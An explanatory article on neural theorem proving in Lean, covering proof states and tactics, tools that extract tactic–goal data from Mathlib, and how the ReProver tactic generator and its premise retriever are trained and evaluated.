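# Neural theorem proving in Lean: connecting language-model tactic generators to the proof assistant

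## Lean, tactics and proof states

Neural theorem proving uses neural networks to find mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In one long-standing design, a language model writes a proof one step at a time. A program called Lean runs each step and returns either an error or a list of the statements that still need a proof. The model uses that list to write its next step.

Lean is a proof assistant in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and it checks the proofs mechanically. It is also a general programming language, and engineers use it to verify software. Lean is attractive for machine learning because it can check a proof without anyone reading it. A person still has to read the theorem's statement, because no checker can verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

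Most mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and proved theorems. It has grown fast: *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) counted about 46,000 lemmas, *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 160,000 theorems, and *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reported 255,000 proofs. New proofs can use anything in Mathlib, and its proofs are the main human-written material for training a prover.

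### Statements, goals and tactics

A theorem statement in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem gcd_self (n : ℕ) : gcd n n = n
```

The theorem is named `gcd_self`. The parentheses introduce its variable, a natural number n. Hypotheses go in the same place, so `(h : b = 0)` would add the assumption that b is zero and label it h. The claim that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n comes after the last colon.

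`n : ℕ` and `h : b = 0` share a notation because in Lean's foundation, dependent type theory, every object has a type, and a proposition is a type whose members are its proofs. For example, the number 7 is a member of ℕ, and a proof of `gcd n n = n` is a member of the type `gcd n n = n`. Proving a theorem therefore means building an expression, called a proof term, whose type is the theorem's statement.

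Hardly anyone writes long proof terms by hand. The keyword `by` after a statement switches Lean into tactic mode, where the author gives commands and Lean builds the term. The *Tactic Proofs* chapter of the Lean Language Reference defines the vocabulary. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. The proof state is the list of all open goals at one point in a proof. A tactic is a command that solves a goal or replaces it with new goals, and it can also fail. Most tactics act only on the first goal in the list, called the main goal. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

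### One proof, step by step

Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023), in *LeanDojo*, use `gcd_self` as their worked example. It is a good choice, since the proof is short and still branches. The definition of gcd follows Euclid's algorithm and has two clauses, with `%` for the remainder after division:

```
gcd 0 y       = y
gcd (x + 1) y = gcd (y % (x + 1)) (x + 1)
```

The proof also needs two theorems from the library. One is `mod_self`, which is the fact that n % n = 0, and the other is `gcd_zero_left`, the fact that gcd 0 x = x. An existing theorem or definition that a tactic can use is a premise. With those in hand, five tactics are enough:

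```
cases n,
{ unfold gcd },
unfold gcd,
rewrite mod_self,
apply gcd_zero_left
```

This is Lean 3 syntax. Lean 4 has replaced Lean 3 and is not backward-compatible, but goals and tactics work the same way in both. The tree below shows every goal in the proof, with the tactic that acts on it underneath. A tick marks a tactic that closes its goal.

```
n : ℕ ⊢ gcd n n = n
└─ cases n
   ├─ ⊢ gcd 0 0 = 0
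   │  └─ unfold gcd  ✓
   └─ n : ℕ ⊢ gcd (n + 1) (n + 1) = n + 1
      └─ unfold gcd
         └─ n : ℕ ⊢ gcd ((n + 1) % (n + 1)) (n + 1) = n + 1
            └─ rewrite mod_self
               └─ n : ℕ ⊢ gcd 0 (n + 1) = n + 1
                  └─ apply gcd_zero_left  ✓
```

Lean prints a goal as its hypotheses, then the symbol ⊢, then the claim. At the root, neither clause of the definition fits `gcd n n`, because n might or might not be zero. `cases n` splits the problem accordingly, and the proof state now holds two goals: one for zero, and one for a number of the form n + 1. (The n in the successor goal is a new variable, one less than the original.)

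In the zero goal, `unfold gcd` replaces `gcd 0 0` with 0, and Lean closes the remaining goal `0 = 0` automatically. In the successor goal, the same command applies the other clause of the definition and produces a longer goal, `gcd ((n + 1) % (n + 1)) (n + 1) = n + 1`. By `mod_self`, any number divided by itself leaves remainder 0, so rewriting with this lemma shortens the goal to `gcd 0 (n + 1) = n + 1`. This is `gcd_zero_left` with n + 1 in place of x, so `apply gcd_zero_left` finishes the proof.

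Goals and tactics alternate down every path, as they do in the proof trees in *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on verified software. The zero and successor branches are independent, so a prover could work on them in either order, or at the same time on different machines. A search that splits a proof state in this way is called a factorised search.

### From tactics to a checked proof

Lean tactics build a proof term that can contain holes, called metavariables, and each open goal is one of these holes. When Lean enters tactic mode, it creates a single hole of type `gcd n n = n`. The tactic `cases n` fills it with an expression that amounts to "if n is zero use `?zero`, otherwise use `?succ`", where `?zero` and `?succ` are new holes. Each later tactic fills a hole, sometimes with an expression that contains new holes. After `apply gcd_zero_left`, no holes remain.

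Holes are not always as independent as these. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 with the transitivity lemma `Nat.le_trans`, which says that a ≤ b and b ≤ c together give a ≤ c. Lean doesn't yet have a middle value, so it produces the goals `2 ≤ ?m` and `?m ≤ 5`, which share the metavariable `?m`. Closing the first goal by choosing 7 for `?m` turns the second into 7 ≤ 5, which is false. Guillaume Lample and colleagues ran into this problem in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022). Their prover checks each state for shared metavariables and splits off only the goals that don't depend on one another.

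Elaboration is the stage in which Lean turns the source text into a full proof term by resolving names, filling in missing types and running the tactics. In the gcd proof, Lean has to work out that `mod_self` means `nat.mod_self`, the version for natural numbers. That theorem holds for every n, so Lean must also find the right instance, here the one for n + 1. The resulting term is far more explicit than the source text and hard for a person to read.

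The finished term then goes to the kernel, the small trusted part of Lean that only checks proof terms. The kernel checks that the term has the type `gcd n n = n`, without reference to tactics such as `cases` or `rewrite`. A bug in a tactic can therefore produce a confusing error message but not a false theorem, provided that the finished term reaches the kernel. Lample and colleagues note that tactics do sometimes build incorrect terms and rely on the kernel to catch them. The official kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself for cross-checking.

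If the kernel accepts the term, Lean adds `gcd_self` to the environment, the collection of all definitions and theorems loaded in a session. Lean processes a file one declaration at a time, and each declaration can use only what is already in the environment. When Lean reaches `gcd_self`, the environment contains `nat.mod_self`, from an imported file, and `gcd_zero_left`, from earlier in the same file. It doesn't yet contain `gcd_self`, so neither this proof nor any earlier one can use the theorem, which rules out circular arguments.

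Which tactics work also depends on the environment. Yang and colleagues connected ChatGPT to Lean and gave it the theorem a + b + c = a + c + b. ChatGPT proposed `ring`, a tactic that proves identities like this one, but Lean returned an error because the file had not imported `ring`.

### What the source file leaves out

The five lines of the gcd proof don't contain the goal `gcd 0 (n + 1) = n + 1` or any other intermediate goal. These goals exist only while Lean runs the proof, so a reader of the file has to work them out, as in the tree above.

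Real library code is often terser still. The current Lean 4 proof of the theorem, which the search site LeanSearch displays, is a single line:

```
cases n <;> simp [gcd_succ]
```

The symbol `<;>` applies the tactic on its right to every goal that the tactic on its left produces. The simplifier `simp` repeatedly rewrites a goal using a large database of library equations and any that the author adds, here `gcd_succ`, the successor clause of the definition. The line proves the same fact as the five tactics above, with even fewer visible steps.

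A person using Lean can see the current proof state in a side panel of the editor, which updates as the cursor moves through the proof. Lean computes these states during elaboration and keeps them in a side table, known as info trees (Lean Language Reference, *Elaboration and Compilation*). A model trained only on the source files would get the tactics without the goals they were written for. To collect both, researchers have to run Lean over the whole library and save the states as they arise.

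### The five-part loop

A tactic generator is a model that takes a proof state and outputs candidate next tactics. A working prover built around one needs five parts: mined data, the generator, an interface to Lean, a search procedure and a final check.

The generator learns to produce a tactic when given a proof state. Its training data are tactic–goal pairs, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic that a human applied to it. The proof of `gcd_self` yields five pairs, one of which matches the state `n : ℕ ⊢ gcd ((n + 1) % (n + 1)) (n + 1) = n + 1` with the tactic `rewrite mod_self`. The dataset that Yang and colleagues extracted from Mathlib has 217,776 tactics.

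To prove a new theorem, the generator receives the current proof state and writes a batch of candidate tactics. ReProver, the model that Yang and colleagues trained, writes 64 per state. The interface is the software that sends these tactics to Lean and reads back new proof states or errors. Examples include LeanDojo, Pantograph and the Lean REPL (read-eval-print loop), a running Lean process that accepts commands one at a time.

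Several suggested tactics may succeed, each leading to a different state, so the program has to choose which state to try next. Han and colleagues keep the states in a queue ordered by score. Their program takes the state with the best score, generates tactics with the model, runs them, and adds any new states to the queue. It stops when a state has no goals left, the queue is empty, or it runs out of time or steps.

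When no goals remain, the prover still has to write the successful tactics out as an ordinary Lean proof and have Lean compile it, including the kernel check. This final check can catch errors even though Lean has already run every tactic. Kripner and Straka found that an older version of the Lean REPL skipped the kernel and accepted some wrong proofs. They now export every proof as standalone code and check it again.

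The final check must also look for `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry` with only a warning, which is convenient for a person halfway through a proof but could lead an automated pipeline to accept an unfinished one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a theorem depends on. The list includes `sorryAx` if the theorem's proof or anything it relies on uses `sorry`.

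The cycle of generator, interface and search may repeat hundreds of times for a single theorem. Some systems also add the proofs they find to the training data. Provers that use this cycle are step-by-step provers, because they run each tactic in Lean before generating the next. A whole-proof prover writes a complete proof before Lean checks it.

Researchers mostly compare provers on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formalised problems, largely from mathematics competitions, with half the problems set aside for testing. The usual score is pass@k, the share of theorems a system proves in at least one of k attempts. A pass@16 score is not directly comparable to a pass@1 score because it allows sixteen attempts instead of one.

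### Where the loop came from

Daniel Whalen's Holophrasm paired a neural network with proof search in 2016. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever introduced language models to this approach in 2020 with GPT-f. GPT-f proved theorems in Metamath, a proof assistant without tactics, where each step means choosing the next theorem to apply.

Han, Polu and colleagues brought the approach to Lean in 2021. Their model had to write tactics as free text, including arguments of any complexity. To train it, they built the first dataset of Lean tactic proofs. Lample and colleagues followed in 2022 with factorised search.

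All of these Lean provers depended on private code or data, and some needed thousands of GPU-days. In 2023, Yang and colleagues publicly released LeanDojo, which includes the extraction tool, the interface, the dataset and a prover that trains in five days on one GPU. Models that generate whole proofs have since scored higher on MiniF2F. Kripner and Straka still rebuilt the loop from scratch in October 2026, partly because nobody can compare a small model with search to a large model at equal compute without an open version to test.

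## Extracting tactic–goal pairs from Mathlib

Since 2021, several groups have built tools that run Lean over Mathlib and record each tactic and the goals it acted on. The tools hook into Lean at different points. Their definitions of a single step also differ, which matters a lot for search.

### LeanStep

LeanStep, which Han and colleagues released in 2021, is a dataset of string pairs, one for every use of a tactic in Lean's core library and Mathlib. The input is the proof state as Lean 3 prints it, and the target is the tactic as its author typed it.

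*Proof recording in Lean 3*, by the paper's co-author Jason Rute, documents how the tool works. It downloads its own copies of the core library and Mathlib and inserts logging code into them. Lean then runs on the modified files, which takes many hours, and the logging code records proof states with their file names and positions. Because the log doesn't divide the source text into tactics, a custom parser uses it as a guide to split every tactic proof in the source files into tactics and their arguments. A final script cleans the result and writes out the training pairs.

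Rute himself calls the parser ad hoc, and it proved to be the weak point because Lean users can define new tactics and notation, and a parser outside Lean has to handle all of them. When Yang and colleagues tested the tool in August 2023, it no longer worked with recent versions of Mathlib. It also did not show where the premises in a tactic came from.

### Tracing with LeanDojo

LeanDojo, by Yang and colleagues, uses Lean itself to parse the source files. It relies on built-in options that Lean 3 had by then gained for exporting syntax trees and proof states. This process, called tracing, works on other Lean projects as well as Mathlib.

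Tracing produces an import graph, with a node for each file and an edge wherever one file imports another. It also produces an abstract syntax tree for each file, with nodes for its theorems, tactics and arguments. A program can use the graph and the trees to work out which theorems a given proof could have used, which is useful for retrieval (choosing premises to show the generator).

LeanDojo stores the proof state before and after each tactic, which is enough to rebuild a proof tree like the one for `gcd_self`.

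Premises were harder to extract because proofs refer to them by short names such as `mod_self`, and Lean 3 could not export the full names that it finds for them during elaboration. Yang and colleagues therefore patched Lean 3 to log the elaborator's input and output. The input, which Lean 3 calls a pre-expression, contains the short name and its position in the source, and the output contains the full name and the place where the library defines it. LeanDojo can then link `mod_self` in the gcd file to a theorem in a different file. The patch works on versions of Lean 3 from after March 24, 2022. LeanDojo uses the patched Lean only for extraction, not for checking proofs, so a mistake in the patch can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

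Lean 4 needs no patch, because an ordinary Lean program can read the info trees in which Lean keeps its proof states and resolved names. LeanDojo's program for this is a file called `ExtractData.lean`. According to LeanDojo's *Source code for lean_dojo.data_extraction.trace*, a tracing run has these steps:

1. Clone the project at a fixed commit and build it.
2. Copy `ExtractData.lean` into the project folder and run it over the files in parallel. For each Lean file it writes an `.ast.json` file, which is the syntax tree with proof states and full names attached, and a `.dep_paths` file, which lists the imports.
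3. Check that every compiled file has both outputs, and log a warning for any that are missing.
4. Merge the outputs into one `.trace.xml` file per source file.

Tracing a project takes about one and a half times as long as compiling it, according to the code's documentation. For Mathlib, this is about an hour on 32 processors with at least 32 GB of memory, according to LeanDojo's *User Guide*. LeanDojo therefore traces each version of a project once and caches the result.

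### One record, field by field

The Mathlib theorem `real.angle.to_real_pi_div_two` states that the angle π/2, converted to a real number, is π/2. It is less trivial than it sounds. Angles in Mathlib wrap around at 2π, so the conversion has to pick one real number for each angle, and it picks the one that is greater than −π and at most π. The proof has to check that π/2 lies in that range. Slightly abridged, the record in the Lean 3 dataset starts like this:

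```
full_name:  real.angle.to_real_pi_div_two
file_path:  src/analysis/special_functions/trigonometric/angle.lean
start:      [512, 9]
end:        [513, 56]
```

The rest of the record covers two tactics, one in each column:

| Field | First tactic | Second tactic |
|---|---|---|
| `tactic` | `split` | `linarith [pi_pos]` |
| `state_before` | `⊢ -π < π / 2 ∧ π / 2 ≤ π` | `⊢ -π < π / 2` |
| `state_after` | two goals: `⊢ -π < π / 2` and `⊢ π / 2 ≤ π` | no goals |
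| `annotated_tactic` | `split` | `linarith [<a>pi_pos</a>]` |
| `full_name` of the premise | none | `real.pi_pos` |
| `def_pos` of the premise | none | `[122, 7]` |
| `def_path` of the premise | none | `src/analysis/special_functions/trigonometric/basic.lean` |

The fields at the top give the theorem's location, from line 512, column 9 to line 513, column 56 of `angle.lean`. The full record also includes the repository's URL and the commit, since the same line numbers could refer to different code in a later commit.

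The tactic `split` breaks a claim of the form "A and B" into two goals, and `state_after` lists both. `linarith` proves linear inequalities and may use the extra facts in square brackets, here `pi_pos`, the theorem that π is greater than zero. The tags around `pi_pos` in `annotated_tactic` mark it as a premise. The rows below give its full name, `real.pi_pos`, and the line, column and file of its definition. Each training pair has `state_before` as the input and `tactic` as the target, so this theorem contributes two pairs.

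Those two pairs are not a complete proof of the theorem. The proof in Mathlib is a single line:

```
to_real_coe_eq_self_iff.2 $ by split; linarith [pi_pos]
```

The proof term before `by` reduces the claim about angles to the two inequalities. LeanDojo records only tactics, so the record begins after that reduction. The semicolon causes another gap. In Lean 3, the semicolon works like `<;>` in Lean 4, so `linarith [pi_pos]` ran on both inequalities, but the record contains only the run on −π < π/2.

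Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the tactics in a record don't always form a complete proof when the original proof mixes tactics with terms. They don't consider this a problem for training a generator, which seems right, since each pair is still a valid example of a tactic that worked on a state. It would be a problem for replaying the records as proofs.

### How many steps Mathlib yields

The Lean 3 dataset comes from the Mathlib version of October 11, 2023. It has 98,734 theorems and 217,776 tactics from 3,384 files. About 59% of the tactics use at least one premise, and those use 2.13 premises on average. A companion file lists 130,262 theorems and definitions that can serve as premises, with their source code. The Lean 4 dataset, from ten days later, has 102,514 theorems, 213,067 tactics and 152,695 premises.

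This is little data for a language model, at roughly two tactics per theorem. Yang and colleagues say they can't keep improving a prover just by making the model larger, because there are too few human proofs to train it on.

Later tools extract more steps from Mathlib. l3lab's *ntp-mathlib* has 307,049 examples from Mathlib at Lean v4.4.0, released in late 2023. That is 44% more steps than the Lean 4 version of LeanDojo's dataset, which is at most a few months older. Mathlib did not grow nearly that fast, so most of the difference must come from how the tools count steps. Each *ntp-mathlib* example also includes the source text before the tactic, so a model can see definitions and lemmas from earlier in the same file.

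*Lean4trace*, by Nesterov, Kapushev and Burtsev, is a tool that runs inside the Lean 4 compiler and has full access to its internal state. It extracted 352,000 proof states in 31 minutes with 17 GB of memory, while LeanDojo extracted 273,000 in an hour and used 48 GB. Nesterov and colleagues then trained a model with 299 million parameters on Lean4trace's data, using LeanDojo's training and evaluation pipeline. Its pass@1 on held-out Mathlib theorems was 56.3%, compared with 48.6% for a model trained on LeanDojo's data.

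### Why human tactics suit search badly

A step-by-step prover benefits most from Lean when each step is short and affects one goal, because Lean then returns the result of every small decision. But Mathlib contributors want proofs that are compact and easy to maintain, and they pack a lot into one tactic. LeanDojo leaves each tactic as written.

`calc` blocks show the problem well. They prove an equation or inequality through a chain of intermediate expressions. The Mathlib theorem `tsub_eq_tsub_of_add_eq_add` proves a − b = c − d from the hypothesis h : a + d = c + b like this:

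```
calc a - b = a + d - d - b := by rw [add_tsub_cancel_right]
  _ = c + b - b - d := by rw [h, tsub_right_comm]
  _ = c - d := by rw [add_tsub_cancel_right]
```

The underscore stands for the right-hand side of the line above, and `rw` replaces one side of an equation with the other. Lean treats the whole block as one tactic, so a generator that learns from it has to produce both intermediate expressions and all three small proofs before Lean gives it any feedback. The point of running Lean after each step is to avoid making the generator write a whole proof at once.

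Much the same happens with `cases` and `induction`. In Lean 4 an author can write the proof of each case inside the tactic, and a `cases` block can then contain the entire rest of the proof. Authors also nest tactic blocks inside terms, as in this line from Mathlib's complex analysis files:

```
exact ⟨by rw [aeval_algHom_apply, hw, map_zero], rfl⟩
```

The angle brackets combine proofs of two claims into one proof that both hold. A tactic block inside the term proves the left claim, with three rewrites merged into one `rw`. Merged rewrites are very common in Mathlib, and they hide the goals between rewrites.

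Some tactics don't fit a tree of separate goals. `all_goals` and `<;>` run a tactic on several goals at once. With `try`, `iterate` and `any_goals`, the set of goals a tactic affects depends on what happens when it runs. Others, such as `rotate_left`, only reorder the open goals.

### Breaking the tactics up

*LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) describes a tool that converts Mathlib proofs into trees of small steps, which Kripner and Straka extended for NanoProof. The conversion starts by matching tactics to goals. Lean shows only the lists of open goals before and after a tactic, with no guarantee about how the two correspond. LeanTree works out the correspondence with code from Paperproof, a program that draws Lean proofs as diagrams, and builds a tree with a single goal at each node.

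LeanTree then replaces complex tactics with simpler ones. The `calc` block above becomes:

```
have h1 : a - b = a + d - d - b
have h2 : a + d - d - b = c + b - b - d
have h3 : c + b - b - d = c - d
exact Trans.trans h1 (Trans.trans h2 h3)
```

A `have` tactic states an intermediate claim, opens a new goal for its proof, and adds the claim to the hypotheses of the main goal. Each rewrite from the original block becomes a step on one of the new goals, and the last line chains the three equations. The generator still has to generate the intermediate expressions, but it now proposes them one at a time, and Lean checks each proposal.

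LeanTree turns a `cases` block into a bare `cases n` and moves the proofs of the individual cases into separate steps. When `cases` runs without explicit names, Lean generates a name for the new variable that later tactics can't refer to. The original proof may have named the variable `n'` and used that name later, so LeanTree adds a tactic, `case succ n'`, that isn't in the source.

LeanTree masks each nested block and opens a new goal in its place. In the `exact` example, `rfl` stays where it is because it is a term there, and the rewriting becomes a separate branch. LeanTree also splits merged rewrites into individual `rw` steps.

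Finally, LeanTree merges goals that share a metavariable, because a prover can't work on them independently. It runs the whole tree in Lean from the root down and discards the tree if it can't verify every step. In 2025 this process lost 23.0% of Mathlib's tactic proofs and left 74,706. According to Kripner and colleagues, 28.6% of the problems came from `calc` and from `conv`, a mode for rewriting inside part of an expression. By October 2026 Kripner and Straka had cut the loss to 9.53%. Their current dataset has 92,927 verified trees and 287,000 steps, from Mathlib at Lean v4.27.0. Each step is labeled with its distance from the end of the proof, which a model can learn to predict and use to guide search.

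NanoProof doesn't show how much the simplification helps, because Kripner and Straka didn't train a comparison model on the original tactics. The closest thing to a test comes from Nesterov and colleagues, who broke up only `rw` and `simp`. Splitting `rw` was easy, since it applies its rules in the order given, and added 110,000 proof states. `simp` can apply its rules in any order and any number of times, so they had to search for an equivalent sequence. In one of their examples, `simp [h1, h2, h3]` became `simp [h2]`, then `simp [h1]`, then `simp [h2]` again, and `h3` wasn't needed. The search took 11 hours and added 37,700 states.

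With the extra steps, pass@1 rose from 56.3% to 58.0% on Mathlib theorems but fell from 35.6% to 30.0% on MiniF2F. Many competition problems can be solved with a few strong tactics, and a model trained on many single rewrites may use those tactics less often, though Nesterov and colleagues did not test that explanation. Their result may not apply to factorised search, which benefits more from steps that each act on one goal.

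They also looked for places where human authors could have used more automation. They ran tactics such as `aesop` and `norm_num`, which need no user guidance, on every state in the data. These tactics closed 23.6% of the goals. `aesop` alone closed 21.8%, although it makes up only 0.13% of the tactics in the source. A generator that imitates Mathlib will therefore rarely propose `aesop`, even where it would close the goal at once. Finding the successful runs took seven days of computation, and adding them to the training data raised the Mathlib score to 57.6% but lowered the MiniF2F score to 33.6%.

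### What extraction misses

The largest gap is proofs with no tactics. Many Mathlib proofs are terms, often a single application of an earlier theorem, and a tool that collects tactics gets nothing from them. We can roughly estimate the gap from Kripner and Straka's figures. If 92,927 trees remain after a loss of 9.53%, Mathlib has about 103,000 tactic proofs out of 255,000 proofs in all, so about 60% contain no tactic block that LeanTree could use.

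In 2021, Han and colleagues found a way to use these proofs. Every part of a proof term has a type and a set of variables in scope. If the type becomes the goal and the variables become the hypotheses, the result looks like an ordinary proof state. For example, the term `gcd_zero_left (n + 1)` has the type `gcd 0 (n + 1) = n + 1`. This goal is the input for two training examples, one with the target `exact (gcd_zero_left (n + 1))` and the other with the target `apply (gcd_zero_left)`. The method works on the finished term of any proof, including a tactic proof, so it produces far more examples than tactics alone.

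These examples are noisy, however. Finished terms are much more verbose than what a person would type, and Lean omits deeply nested parts when it prints them, so it can't always parse the output. Han and colleagues used the examples only as auxiliary training data, marked with separate keywords so the model could distinguish them from human tactics.

*Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) takes the proof state at the point where a term occurs, on the grounds that this is simpler than converting a complex term into equivalent tactics. It also extracts the separate steps inside `have` blocks.

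Tactic data can also miss premises. LeanDojo records the premises named in a tactic, but `simp` also uses library equations that aren't named there. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025), which trains a model to pick theorems for an automated prover, collects premises from the finished proof term, where those equations appear. It also adds any theorem or definition named in `rw` or `simp`, because Lean can sometimes unfold a definition without leaving a trace in the term. The tools in *Data extraction from Lean libraries* similarly list everything a theorem depends on and mark the parts that came from the simplifier.

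According to its *Limitations and Caveats*, LeanDojo finds theorems by the keywords `theorem` and `lemma`, so it skips any declared with `def`. It also can't extract data from the Lean 4 repository itself.

None of these datasets include failed attempts, because the published proofs in the library contain only the steps that worked. Yang and colleagues point out that without them it can be hard to tell how anyone found the proof, and they think this makes human tactics harder for a model to learn from.

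### Lean Scout

The Mathlib Initiative's *Lean Scout* is a current alternative for anyone who wants fresh data. A project adds it as a dependency and runs one command:

```
lake run scout --command tactics --parquet --library MyLibrary
```

Lean Scout starts a separate Lean process for each file and writes a record for each use of a tactic. The record contains the tactic's text and position and the goals before and after it. For each goal, it also lists the constants (theorems and definitions) that appear in the term the tactic built. This should capture many of the premises that `simp` uses but the tactic's text doesn't name. Another field shows which old goal each new goal came from, which LeanTree has to work out itself.

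Lean Scout doesn't filter or simplify the data it extracts. The Mathlib Initiative deliberately removed its filtering options so that users decide what to discard. Users have to make these choices because the output includes records for whole sequences of tactics as well as individual ones, so each record has a `kind` field that gives its syntax type. If a file contains an error, Lean Scout writes no records for it and reports a failure, which is safer than omitting the data silently.

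A ready-made dataset, *Mathlib Tactics*, is also available for Mathlib v4.29.1. Its records include the goals before each tactic and the constants it used, which is enough to train a tactic generator. They lack some fields in Lean Scout's current output, including the goals after the tactic and the links between old and new goals, so building proof trees for factorised search would require running Lean Scout.

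## Training a tactic generator and giving it premises

A tactic generator learns from tactic–goal pairs much as other language models learn from text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human tactic in each pair as probable as possible given the proof state, which means minimising this loss over all the pairs:

```
loss = −log p(tactic | state)
     = −[ log p(y₁ | state) + log p(y₂ | y₁, state) + … ]
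```

The symbols y₁, y₂ and so on stand for the tactic's tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. The loss is zero if the model assigns the human-written tactic a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

Lean doesn't run during this phase, so a different tactic that would also have worked counts as a mistake. In the gcd proof, a person applied `rewrite mod_self` to the goal `gcd ((n + 1) % (n + 1)) (n + 1) = n + 1`. In Lean 4, `simp` would close that goal outright, but suggesting it would still count as a mistake.

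Some groups give the model more than the proof state. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, added the theorem's name, which hints at where the theorem is in Mathlib and therefore which lemmas are available. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, added the tactics that led to the current state. Yang and colleagues added premises.

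### ReProver's generator

ReProver dates from 2023 and much stronger provers now exist, but Yang and colleagues published all of it and tested its parts separately. The generator is a ByT5 model with 299 million parameters. It reads and writes raw bytes, while most language models split text into fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Yang and colleagues chose it because Lean code is full of symbols like ℕ and ⊢, which a ready-made vocabulary may handle badly.

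The drawback is longer inputs. The symbol ℕ alone takes three bytes, and the computation this kind of model needs grows with the square of the input length, so Yang and colleagues cut the input off at 2,300 tokens.

The tactic generator started from a general-purpose public checkpoint and was trained only on human-written tactics from Mathlib. Training it and the retriever took 120 GPU hours, compared with more than 1,000 for earlier Lean provers.

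Without premises in its input, a generator has to memorise the names of Mathlib's lemmas and the goals they suit, which it can't do for lemmas absent from its training data. Yang and colleagues give the example of the goal `gcd n n = n`. From the state alone, the model's top suggestion is `rw [Nat.gcd_comm]`, which swaps the two arguments of gcd and so leaves the goal unchanged. With the definition of gcd and the lemma `mod_self` placed before the state, its top suggestion is `cases n`, the first step of the human proof. They picked those two premises by hand, so the example shows only what good premises can do.

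### The retriever

Choosing premises automatically is the retriever's job. It is a second ByT5 model that turns any piece of text into a vector: it computes a vector for each position in the text and averages them. Calling this function f, the score of a premise p for a state s is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

```
sim(s, p) = f(s) · f(p) / ( ‖f(s)‖ ‖f(p)‖ )
```

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Yang and colleagues compute the vectors for all premises in advance, so they run the model only once for each new state. They place the 100 highest-scoring premises in front of the state, but only 10 to 15 fit within the 2,300 tokens.

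To train the retriever, they use batches of eight states. For each state they draw one premise that the human tactic used and three others, which makes 32 premises and 256 state–premise pairs per batch. The label lᵢⱼ is 1 if the tactic for state i used premise j, and 0 if it didn't. The loss is the sum of squared errors:

```
L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ( lᵢⱼ − sim(sᵢ, pⱼ) )²
```

A premise that the tactic used and that has a similarity of 0.8 adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the loss. An unrelated premise with a similarity of 0.3 adds 0.09. Training with this loss, called a contrastive loss, therefore moves a state's vector towards the premises it needs and away from the rest. Because the sum covers all 256 pairs, premises drawn for one state also serve as negative examples for the other seven.

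Yang and colleagues made two changes to this standard method, both of which depend on data that LeanDojo extracts. First, the retriever considers only accessible premises, those defined earlier in the same file or in an imported file. This cuts the number of candidates from 130,262 to an average of 33,160 by removing premises that Lean would reject.

The second change is to take one of the three negative examples from the same file as the correct premise. When all the negatives were drawn at random, the trained retriever often picked the wrong premise from the right file. A random negative usually comes from an unrelated part of mathematics and is easy to reject, whereas lemmas from the same file, such as two about gcd, can look much alike.

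### What retrieval adds

Yang and colleagues set aside 2,000 theorems for testing in two ways, one of which is a random split. They argue that random splits overestimate how well provers perform, because Mathlib authors often write blocks of nearly identical theorems. In the file on quaternions, for instance, `conj_conj_mul` and `conj_mul_conj` are next to each other and have the same proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If one is in the training set, a model can prove the other by copying its proof.

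In the other split, `novel_premises`, every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. The table gives the share of the premises in human tactics that each retriever ranks first, and the share it ranks in its top ten. BM25 is a classical keyword-matching formula that involves no learning.

| Retriever | Random, top 1 | Random, top 10 | Novel premises, top 1 | Novel premises, top 10 |
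|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.7% | 17.2% | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| ReProver's retriever | 13.5% | 38.4% | 9.1% | 27.6% |
| The same, searching all premises | 11.7% | 36.2% | 7.1% | 23.1% |
| The same, without same-file negatives | 10.8% | 33.1% | 7.9% | 25.7% |

Both changes help, but the best retriever still misses most of the needed premises. Since the generator receives only 10 to 15 premises, it often has to rely on what it learned in training to produce the right lemma.

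For the full test, Yang and colleagues combined the generator with a search and allowed one ten-minute attempt per theorem. Their comparisons included `tidy`, a Mathlib tactic that tries fixed heuristics, and GPT-4 as a generator without extra training.

| Prover | Lean 3, random | Lean 3, novel premises | Lean 4, random | Lean 4, novel premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tidy` | 23.8% | 5.3% | – | – |
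| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% | – | – |
| ReProver's generator without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% | 44.5% | 16.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% | 48.6% | 19.9% |

Retrieval gives a small gain of 3.1 to 4.1 percentage points in all four columns. The relative gain is larger on novel premises, where the model proves 13% more theorems with retrieval in Lean 3 and 23% more in Lean 4, against 8% and 9% on the random splits. One would expect this, since the model can't recall from memory a lemma it has never seen in use.

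The choice of premises still matters. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator with 1.7 billion parameters that receives eight premises with each state, chosen by PS-2, a selector with 8 billion parameters. With PS-2, the generator solved 79.9% of MiniF2F test problems in 32 attempts. Replacing PS-2 with rule-based selectors that come with Lean, and changing nothing else, lowered this to 75.8% with SineQuoNon and 67.6% with MePo.

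The test somewhat favours PS-2, because the generator was trained on PS-2's premises. It also has no run without premises, so it shows that bad premises hurt performance but not how much premises help overall. Some recent step-by-step provers, including NanoProof, use no retrieval and take only the proof state as input.

### The argument over the test split

All the provers in the table above score far lower on `novel_premises` than on the random split. Yang and colleagues think `novel_premises` better measures a prover's ability. Several Mathlib contributors disputed this in the summer of 2023, in a thread Yang opened on the Lean community's chat server (Yang 2023, *Releasing LeanDojo*).

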